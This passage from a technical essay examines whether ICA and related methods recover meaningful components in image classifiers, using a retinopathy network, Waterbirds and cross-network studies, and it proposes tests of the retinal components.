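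ICA minimises the left side, while subspace analysis minimises only the part between groups. Subspace analysis can often be done by running ICA first and then looking for the best grouping of its components. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz prove in *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* that this works under certain conditions, for example if each group's distribution is spherically symmetric. Lesion amounts can't be negative and are usually near zero, so their distributions aren't spherically symmetric, but the procedure may still work for them.

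Independence between groups does not determine the axes inside a group. If bleeding and deposits form one group and blur another, the analysis could separate lesions from blur but not bleeding from deposits. That would still support something close to de la Torre and colleagues' conclusion that ICA filters out artefacts. But if blurred photographs tend to come from sicker patients, lesions and blur belong in the same group. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) studies what the data still determine about the mixing matrix when only groups of sources are independent.

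Another response is to estimate the correlations along with the components, as *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure* (2015) does. The paper points out that ordinary ICA output is useless for studying linear correlations, because ICA sets them to zero, whatever they were in the sources.

### The same lesions in different populations

Independence is a property of a population, so the choice of images can create or destroy it. Suppose there are two kinds of lesion, each present in half of all eyes, independently of the other. An eye's grade is the number of kinds it has, so a quarter of eyes have grade 0, half have grade 1 and a quarter have grade 2.

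Over the whole population, knowing whether an eye has one lesion does not help predict whether it has the other. Among eyes of grade 1, exactly one lesion is present, so the lesions have a correlation of $-1$. The lesions are therefore independent in the population but not once the grade is known. A test on pooled images and a test within a grade can give different results and both be correct.

The share of healthy eyes also matters. The table shows the result of an ICA that maximises the total squared kurtosis, assuming that the network's features contain the two lesions in an invertible linear mixture.

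| Images in the analysis | Healthy eyes | Correlation between the lesions | ICA components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 25% | 0 | The two lesions |
| Equal numbers of each grade | 33% | 0.33 | Each has a correlation of 0.99 with one lesion |
| Extra healthy eyes | 74% | 0.40 | The number of lesions, and the difference between them |
| No healthy eyes | 0% | −0.50 | No preferred axes, since every direction has the same kurtosis |

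The lesions and the network are the same in every row. With 74% healthy eyes, about the share in the retinopathy training set, one component is the grade itself, and the second is positive for one lesion and negative for the other. An analyst using data from a screening programme, where most eyes are healthy, would get a different account of what the network uses than one using data from a specialist clinic.

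The published weights suggest that the retinopathy components are dependent within grades. The covariance of two components over all images is their average covariance within grades plus the covariance of their grade averages, and whitening makes this sum zero. Positive values of all three components push the score towards grade 0, so all three averages are probably higher in healthy eyes, which would make the covariance of the grade averages positive. The average covariance within grades would then have to be negative. De la Torre and colleagues could check this from the component values they already have.

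### Factors that vary together

Many real factors are correlated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of foot length and body height. We can imagine either changing alone, but a model trained only on data from typical people may combine them into one "size" factor.

The team tested this with 4,260 variational autoencoders, most of them trained without labels. These networks compress a picture into a short list of numbers, called codes, and then reconstruct it. The models used various penalties or settings meant to give each factor its own code. The team chose pictures from collections with known factors so that two factors were correlated while the others varied independently.

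On *Shapes3D*, the correlated factors were object size and viewing angle. The team scored how hard it was to separate two factors in the codes, with higher scores meaning more entanglement. At the strongest correlation, size and viewing angle scored 0.38, while the median for uncorrelated pairs was 0.09. Without any correlation, size and viewing angle scored 0.08. The effect was much smaller in the other two collections, at 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16.

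In the entangled models, one code typically followed the change that both factors shared, and another followed the smaller deviations from it. This resembles the sum and difference in the lesion example. Träuble and colleagues also prove that if the codes must be independent but the factors are not, a model can match the true distribution of pictures only by entangling the factors. A disentangled model would generate some combinations of factors more often than they occur in the data.

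The team used 100 labelled pictures to fit a linear correction to the two entangled codes, which improved the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels improved it only slightly more, to 0.15. Training on pairs of pictures that differed in a single factor worked even better, often giving perfect disentanglement scores. These models aren't classifiers, and none of the experiments used ICA, but the same conflict arises in ICA because its outputs must also be uncorrelated.

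*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) replaces independence with a weaker requirement, that every combination of factor values be possible, however rare. The lesions meet this requirement even when 74% of the eyes are healthy, because all four combinations still occur. They don't meet it if the analyst removes the healthy eyes. Adding this requirement to existing methods improved disentanglement by more than 60% in relative terms on common benchmarks with correlated factors.

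### Birds and backgrounds

The Waterbirds dataset can be used to test the features of large image classifiers. Each image shows a land bird or water bird pasted onto a new background that usually matches the bird's habitat, so a classifier can do well by using the background. The standard measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird type and background.

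In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) studied fixed features from three pretrained networks. They used 4,795 photographs for training and 5,794 for testing. Linear classifiers predicted both bird type and background well from the features, so they suspected that the two were linearly entangled and looked for a linear map to separate them.

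Their map divides the features into three parts. One part has to predict the bird, another the background, and the third holds whatever else is needed to reconstruct the original features. The training loss also penalises HSIC between the bird part and the background part.

Bird and background are strongly dependent in the original photographs, so penalising dependence there would discourage the correct separation of the two. The team therefore repeated photographs from the rarer groups until all four combinations of bird and background were equally common, and imposed independence on this rebalanced set. The results for a ResNet-50, in percent, were as follows.

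| Input to the linear classifier | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 features | 83.1 | 60.2 |
| 20 principal components of the features | 81.7 | 51.3 |
| The 100 features that respond most to the bird rather than the background | 88.0 | 67.7 |
| The bird part of the linear map | 91.2 | 78.7 |
| 20 principal components of the bird part | 93.9 | 81.7 |
| All features, with training on balanced backgrounds | 92.3 | 82.9 |

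The last row is the team's estimate of the best achievable result. The linear map closed most of the gap, which is good evidence that it can largely separate bird from background in this network. The raw principal components did worse than the full features, another sign that high-variance directions aren't necessarily relevant to the task.

The three networks differed in how far single features already separated the two factors. In ResNet-50 and RegNetY, removing the features that responded mainly to the background helped. Randomly rotating the features beforehand eliminated this benefit, so the original axes had some meaning. In DINOv2, removing single features didn't help, but the linear map did.

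This success depended on labels for both bird and background. The team used them to choose a population in which independence was a sensible goal, and to specify which part of the map should hold the bird and which the background. An analyst running ICA on a retinal classifier has only the grades as labels, and balancing the grades doesn't balance the combinations of lesions.

### When dependent components are still useful

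Hyvärinen argues that testing independence is "not very relevant" in practice, because ICA often finds good components even when they are far from independent. He considers it more important to check whether the components correspond to something real. This is a fair defence of ICA as a way to find axes, but it doesn't support calling the components independent.

The defence generally holds when the sources are pairwise mean independent, meaning that the average of each source in a pair doesn't depend on the value of the other. The recent paper *Beyond independent component analysis* proves that this is generally enough for the data to determine the axes. If it fails for even one source in one pair, the data generally no longer determine them. The blurred photographs satisfy the condition because blur changes the spread of the components but not their averages.

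The sources must also differ enough in shape. If one uses fourth-order statistics, they must all have different kurtosis. In the rotated coins example, knowing $x_1$ doesn't shift the average of $x_2$, so the mixtures are pairwise mean independent, just like the coins. Because the coins have equal kurtosis, pairwise mean independence can't distinguish the two sets of axes, although full independence can.

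Ordinary ICA may miss the right axes even when the data determine them. In simulations with two sources and a million samples, it recovered the sources when the difference in their kurtosis was clearly larger than the remaining fourth-order dependence, and failed when that difference was about equal to the dependence. A new algorithm designed for mean independence did better. However, it needed about ten times as many random starts for each extra dimension, so it is practical for three components but not for 64.

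None of the methods produced nearly independent components from a 64-electrode scalp recording reduced to five dimensions. On a scale of remaining fourth-order dependence from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum), FastICA scored 0.69 and the best ICA method scored 0.54. The new algorithm scored 0.56, yet one of its components clearly captured the subject's eye blinks.

Lesions that tend to occur together violate mean independence, but a modest correlation needn't do much harm. If two factors have correlation $\rho$, the closest pair of uncorrelated components each correlate with their own factor at

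$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\rho} + \sqrt{1-\rho}}{2}$$

If two sources have correlation $\rho$, uncorrelated components can still match both of them at a correlation of 0.99 for $\rho = 0.2$, 0.97 for 0.5 and 0.89 for 0.8. The larger risk is that ICA picks the wrong rotation. With 74% healthy eyes, the two lesions have a correlation of 0.40, so uncorrelated components could match them at 0.98. ICA instead returned the sum and difference of the two lesions, which correlate with each lesion at only 0.84 and 0.55 in absolute value. An analyst can check for this by repeating ICA with different shares of healthy eyes and seeing whether the axes move.

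## Whether the components mean anything in trained image models

Even if the axes stay the same when the share of healthy eyes changes, they could fail to match anything a doctor would recognise. A component explains a prediction only if people can tell what it responds to and the network uses it. The best evidence from image models is on the related question of whether separately trained networks contain the same components.

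### Components shared by five networks

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran FastICA on the last-layer features of five trained image models. ResNet-18 (512 features) and RegNetY-200MF (368) are convolutional networks, ViT-Base and Swin-S (768 each) are transformers, and ResMLP-12 (384) is made of plain feedforward layers. They used 100,000 images, 100 from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

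The team fitted ICA to each network separately and then matched the components, with ViT-Base as the reference. They computed the correlation, across the images, between every ViT-Base component and every component of another network. They paired the two components with the highest correlation, then the two with the highest correlation among those left, and so on. Of the ViT-Base components, 276 had a partner in all four other networks. The same procedure with principal components gave 292.

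These counts don't favour ICA and aren't very informative, because this kind of matching can continue until the smaller network runs out of components, however weak the correlations become. Matching each of the three smaller networks' components to ViT-Base components at random would still have left about 123 common to all four networks.

The strength of the matches is better evidence. For the first 100 pairs between ViT-Base and ResMLP-12, a plot shows clear correlations between matched ICA components and almost none between unmatched ones. For PCA, the matched correlations are weaker and the unmatched ones often aren't close to zero. Yamagiwa and colleagues only plot this comparison for images and don't report an average correlation.

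The image networks may have much in common despite PCA's weak matches, because two networks can hold the same factors in different linear mixtures, which ICA can undo and PCA can't. The team showed this on word vectors by using matched components to translate English words into five other languages. On one dataset, ICA ranked the right translation first 43% of the time and PCA 2%. When the team randomly rotated and rescaled the vectors, ICA stayed at 43% and PCA fell to 0.4%.

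Some of the shared components are easy to describe. One ViT-Base component is high for images of bottles and beer, and the matching components in ResMLP-12, Swin-S and RegNetY-200MF are also high for alcoholic drinks. The team also matched this component to one from a set of word vectors, where the words with high values included "beer", "bottle" and "wine".

Their interpretability scores cover only words, though, and a program computed them. They didn't ask people to rate the image components. For each axis, the program took the top five words, added an intruder word, and divided the intruder's average distance from the five by the average distance among them. ICA scored 1.57, compared with 1.26 for varimax, an older rotation method, and 1.13 for PCA.

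### Shared components or shared classes

The classes could explain much of the agreement between networks. With 1,000 equally common classes, ICA strongly favours components that pick out single classes, and any two networks that can recognise a class would both have a component for it.

ViT-Base provides a partial answer because it was trained to match pictures with text rather than to predict ImageNet classes. Its components still matched those of ResMLP-12 and Swin-S, so components can match across networks that weren't trained on the same labels. But captions also contain the names of objects, and the 100,000 images would form clusters by object in any network that tells the objects apart. The alcohol component covers several classes, so it is broader than a single label, but it may only reflect which classes are similar. A stricter test would be to subtract the class means from the features,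 run ICA again and count the strong matches that remain.

Yamagiwa and colleagues may also have used too few images. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, a 2025 study of how much data ICA needs, FastICA made no progress on small patches of ImageNet pictures with $2d$ samples, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, but found a non-Gaussian direction with $2d^2$. For 768 features, $2d^2$ is about 1.2 million, twelve times as many images as Yamagiwa and colleagues had. Last-layer features probably need fewer samples than pixels because they have much stronger cluster structure, and components that came only from noise wouldn't match across networks. Sample size is less of a concern for the retinopathy study, which had 75,650 photographs and 64 features, for which $2d^2$ is only 8,192.

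Researchers have mostly used other methods on image models since then. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) compares dictionary learning, K-means clustering and SAEs on a ResNet-50. *FACE* (2025) builds on non-negative matrix factorisation. The new ICA results that Barez and colleagues cite come from Liu and Han, who studied language models.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) describes each image as a sum of parts. Let each row of the matrix $F$ hold the features of one image. NMF looks for two smaller matrices with

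$$F \approx U V^T, \qquad U \geq 0,\quad V \geq 0$$

where each column of $V$ is a direction and $U$ records how much of each direction an image contains. Because nothing can be negative, parts can only add up and never cancel, which suits amounts such as the area of bleeding.

Two well-known methods for explaining classifiers, ICE and CRAFT, apply NMF to the images of one class at a time, so differences between classes can't dominate the result as they can in ICA on data pooled across classes. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) compared NMF with PCA and K-means, but not ICA, on the last-layer features of three networks for ten ImageNet classes. These were the results for the ResNet-50:

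| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of coefficients that are zero | Instability across subsets of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

NMF reconstructs the features almost as well as PCA and is much more stable. Fel and colleagues cite user studies by the developers of ICE and CRAFT as evidence that people can interpret the components.

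However, NMF can reconstruct the features well without identifying the factors. Suppose the amounts of bleeding, $z_1$, and fatty deposit, $z_2$, produce the features $f_1 = z_1 + 0.5z_2$ and $f_2 = 0.5z_1 + z_2$. The true directions, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, reconstruct every eye exactly, but so do the feature axes, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, because both features are non-negative. NMF therefore doesn't favor the true directions, whereas ICA could find them if the two amounts were independent and non-Gaussian. NMF also needs non-negative features, and the retinopathy network appears to have no ReLU after its last convolution, so its features can probably be negative.

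### K-means and simulated raters

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used ICA as a baseline in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. Their preferred method was K-means, which sorts the activations into clusters and treats each cluster centre as a direction. To score a direction, they took the five images that activated it most and used another network to measure how similar those images look. K-means scored higher than single units, PCA, ICA, NMF and an SAE, though the paper shows ICA's score only in a plot.

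The team checked this similarity measure against an experiment with people. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. In the simulated version, a program chose the new image most similar to one of the nine strong examples. The program's choices matched people's fairly well for units in the early layers of a ResNet-50 but less well for units in later ones, so the team compared the methods only on an early layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10.

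The ranking therefore may not hold for a last layer, where K-means would tend to return the classes. The score also favours directions whose top images look alike. A component for blur could be real and still score badly, because blurred images can show very different things. K-means directions score higher than single units even in untrained networks, so a high score doesn't show that the network learned the feature.

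### Rotations that make detectors sparse

Like ICA after whitening, the method in Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, searches for a rotation. Each direction, together with a threshold, acts as a detector whose output $y_i$ lies between 0 and 1 at each position in the picture. The method looks for directions such that only a few detectors respond at any position. It minimises

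$$-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{y_i}{\sum_j y_j}$$

averaged over positions. This entropy is close to zero when a single detector accounts for nearly all the response. Further terms rule out trivial solutions, such as one in which no detector ever responds clearly.

The team tested the method on four convolutional networks, using the last layer that still has spatial positions. They used Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Each detector got the label whose marked regions it overlapped best, and the team measured the overlap on separate images. In all four networks, the total overlap was higher for the detectors than for the network's own units.

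Many detectors shared a label, though. When each label counted only once, the method clearly beat the units in a ResNet-18 but only matched them in a VGG16. A method trained on the labels scored much better by this measure. Doumanoglou and colleagues didn't test ICA, although it also returns a rotation and they could have scored it the same way.

### Subspaces chosen by relevance

All these methods look only at the activations, so they can return directions that the network ignores. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, bring in the prediction. For an activation vector $a$, let $c$ describe how the class score responds to each activation. A subspace with the perpendicular unit directions $U_k$ then has the relevance

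$$R_k = (U_k^T a)\cdot(U_k^T c)$$

Their method, DRSA, divides the activations into perpendicular subspaces so that each has very high relevance for some images.

ICA is a special case in which the class score plays no part. If one whitens the activations, uses one-dimensional subspaces and replaces $c$ with $a$, the relevance becomes $(u_k \cdot a)^2$. The average of its square is the average fourth power of the component, which is the quantity that ICA based on kurtosis maximises. (One setting of DRSA also has to change for the match to be exact.)

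To compare methods, the team split the explanation of each prediction into four parts. They removed the image patches most relevant to each part, filled the gaps from the surrounding image, and recorded how fast the class score fell. A lower value in the table means the score fell faster, which indicates a better set of subspaces.

| Choice of subspaces | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
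| Random | 4.07 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| Activations only, with $a$ in place of $c$ | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

Most of the improvement over random subspaces comes from the structure of the activations, which is encouraging for ICA. But the comparison doesn't include ordinary ICA. The activations-only method differs from it because each subspace contains a quarter of all the dimensions. Only the ResNet-18 results come from the end of a network.

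The team also looked for the single direction that preserves the most evidence for a class. On NFNet-F0, the first principal component scored 6.64, which was worse than the 5.46 for a random direction, so high variance was a poor guide to what the network uses.

### Tests with people and labels

People are easily overconfident about what a direction means, and a badly designed test can hide this. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two new images but replaced the strongly activating examples with images of middling activation. These give almost no information about the unit, so participants should have been right half the time. For a ResNet-50 they were right 60% of the time, apparently because they could still rule out the wrong answer from what the unit did not respond to. For a vision transformer, the figure was 53.6%.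 An earlier study had found the ResNet-50 easier to interpret than the vision transformer, but subtracting these baselines reversed the order.

They then designed two tests that participants could not pass by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new image in one test, and described the feature in their own words in the other. The features came from SAEs on six vision transformers, not from ICA, and the analysis used 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least in their descriptions of them. A confident label for an ICA component is therefore weak evidence that the component is meaningful, unless other people independently give it the same label.

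Features that were active in a small region were easier to interpret. Across the six models, their spatial concentration had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the location scores. An ICA component for overall sharpness or exposure could be real even if it failed both tests.

Labels make it possible to test whether a component matches a concept without relying on anyone's impression. *FastCAV* (2025) describes a common procedure, which trains a linear classifier to separate images that show a concept from random images. If the classifier fails, the network hasn't learned the concept well enough at that layer. If it succeeds, the concept is linearly readable, and the analyst can check whether any single component separates the two groups nearly as well.

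Even if a component matches a concept well, it could be responding to something that often appears with the concept. To test for this, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. If a direction represents that attribute, the activation along it should differ between the two images. They found that enlarging an SAE's dictionary can weaken the link between directions and attributes, and that moderate sizes worked best. The same image pairs would work for testing ICA components.

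### Comparison with random directions

When there are only a few components, one of them will usually track a given factor, whichever method produced them. Suppose the best weighted sum of three whitened components has a correlation of $r$ with the amount of lesions. Any single direction then has a correlation of $r\cos\theta$ with the lesions, where $\theta$ is its angle to the direction of that best sum. At least one of any three perpendicular axes has $|\cos\theta| \geq 1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$, and if the axes are chosen at random, the largest $|\cos\theta|$ of the three averages 0.83.

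If $r$ is 0.8, the best of three random axes would correlate with the lesions at about 0.67. A random rotation would therefore often produce something close to the reported finding, that one retinal component follows lesions and the other two don't. Component 2 would support ICA's choice of axes only if its correlation with the lesions were clearly higher than 0.67. With 64 components, the best random axis would have an average correlation of only about 0.3 times $r$, so a close match would be much stronger evidence.

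### Removing a component

To see whether a classifier uses a component, one can set it to its average and check which predictions change. Because the readout is linear, this doesn't require retraining. If $m_i$ is the column of the mixing matrix for component $i$, then

$$f' = f - s_i m_i, \qquad \text{change in the scores} = -s_i\,A m_i$$

Removing one component leaves the others unchanged. In the grade-3 eye from the 2018 study, grade 3 leads grade 4 by 44.0 points, so removing a component would change the prediction to grade 4 only if that component contributed more than 44.0 points to the lead.

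Removing nearly any direction in the classifier-visible subspace will change some predictions, so the analyst should also remove random directions for comparison. A component stands out if, for example, removing it affects only one grade. Setting a component to its average can produce combinations of values that no real image has, because the components are usually dependent. Replacing its value with one from another image of the same grade reduces this problem.

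Removing a component shows whether the readout uses it, but not what in the image activates it. An analyst could find that the classifier needs a component to predict grade 4 and still not know whether the component responds to new blood vessels or to glare from one clinic's camera.

### What heat maps can show

The retinopathy team used heat maps to connect components with lesions. Their method is linear in a component's weights, so before any threshold is applied, the map of a blend of two components is the same blend of their maps. If lesions stand out in the map of component 2, they will also show up, more faintly, in the maps of many other directions. An ophthalmologist who approves the map of component 2 has not compared it with those other maps.

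A heat map can also look convincing because it reproduces structure in the image. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing heat maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and seeing whether the maps change. For some methods, such as guided backpropagation, the maps hardly changed, so they mostly traced edges in the image. Adebayo and colleagues also warned that multiplying a map by the image can make the image's own structure dominate the result. The retinal maps are multiplied by the pixel values in this way, so small bright deposits could stand out only because they are bright.

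Alexander Binder and colleagues replied in 2023 that researchers can read too much into this check. Uninformative noise passes it easily, because noise maps differ from each other. And when only the upper layers are random, strong activations from the layers below are still likely to affect the output, so even a good map should change only partly. The check is useful for spotting maps that don't depend on the network, but a map can pass it and still be inaccurate. Removing the highlighted patches, as Chormai and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

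Even an accurate heat map shows only where something is. Fel and colleagues cite several user studies in which heat maps failed to give people meaningful explanations, and argue that people also need to know what the network detects there. Colin and colleagues used heat maps to score their participants' clicks, but treated the maps only as a proxy for the truth. When they repeated the scoring with a second mapping method, the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

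### A test of the retinal components

The retinopathy team could test all three components on photographs in which specialists have outlined each type of lesion, using eyes that were not used to train the network or fit ICA.

| Question | What the team would need | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Does a component follow one type of lesion? | Outlines of microaneurysms, haemorrhages, fatty deposits, beaded veins and new vessels | Its correlation with the area of each type, against random rotations of the three components |
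| Does it follow something else? | Sharpness, brightness, blink artefacts, camera model and the patient's age | The same correlations |
| Does its map mark the lesions? | The same outlines | The share of lesions marked and the share of marked points that lie on lesions, against maps of random directions |
| Can ophthalmologists recognise it? | Ratings by several of them, without knowing which map is which | Their success with deliberately uninformative maps |
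| Do the lesions drive it? | Copies of photographs with one type of lesion painted over, and copies with added blur | The change in each component |
| Does the classifier use it? | The readout weights and the test photographs | The grades that change when it is removed, against random directions |

The team should calculate the correlations within each grade. Otherwise any component that follows severity will correlate with every type of lesion, because sicker eyes tend to have more of each.

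The blind ratings could be a small project. An ophthalmologist could see the maps of all three components for each of 30 eyes, in random order, and pick the one that best matches the lesions. The probability of picking component 2 at least 16 times by guessing is only about 2%, so that result would show that its maps differ from those of the other two components. The team would still need maps of random directions to test the choice of axes.

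The edited photographs would help most with components 0 and 1, which the authors describe as not directly related to lesions. If blurring a photograph shifts component 0 but painting over the haemorrhages does not, the component probably measures image quality. If removing it then lowers kappa, the network has been using image quality to grade the disease, and its grades could change when a hospital buys a new camera.
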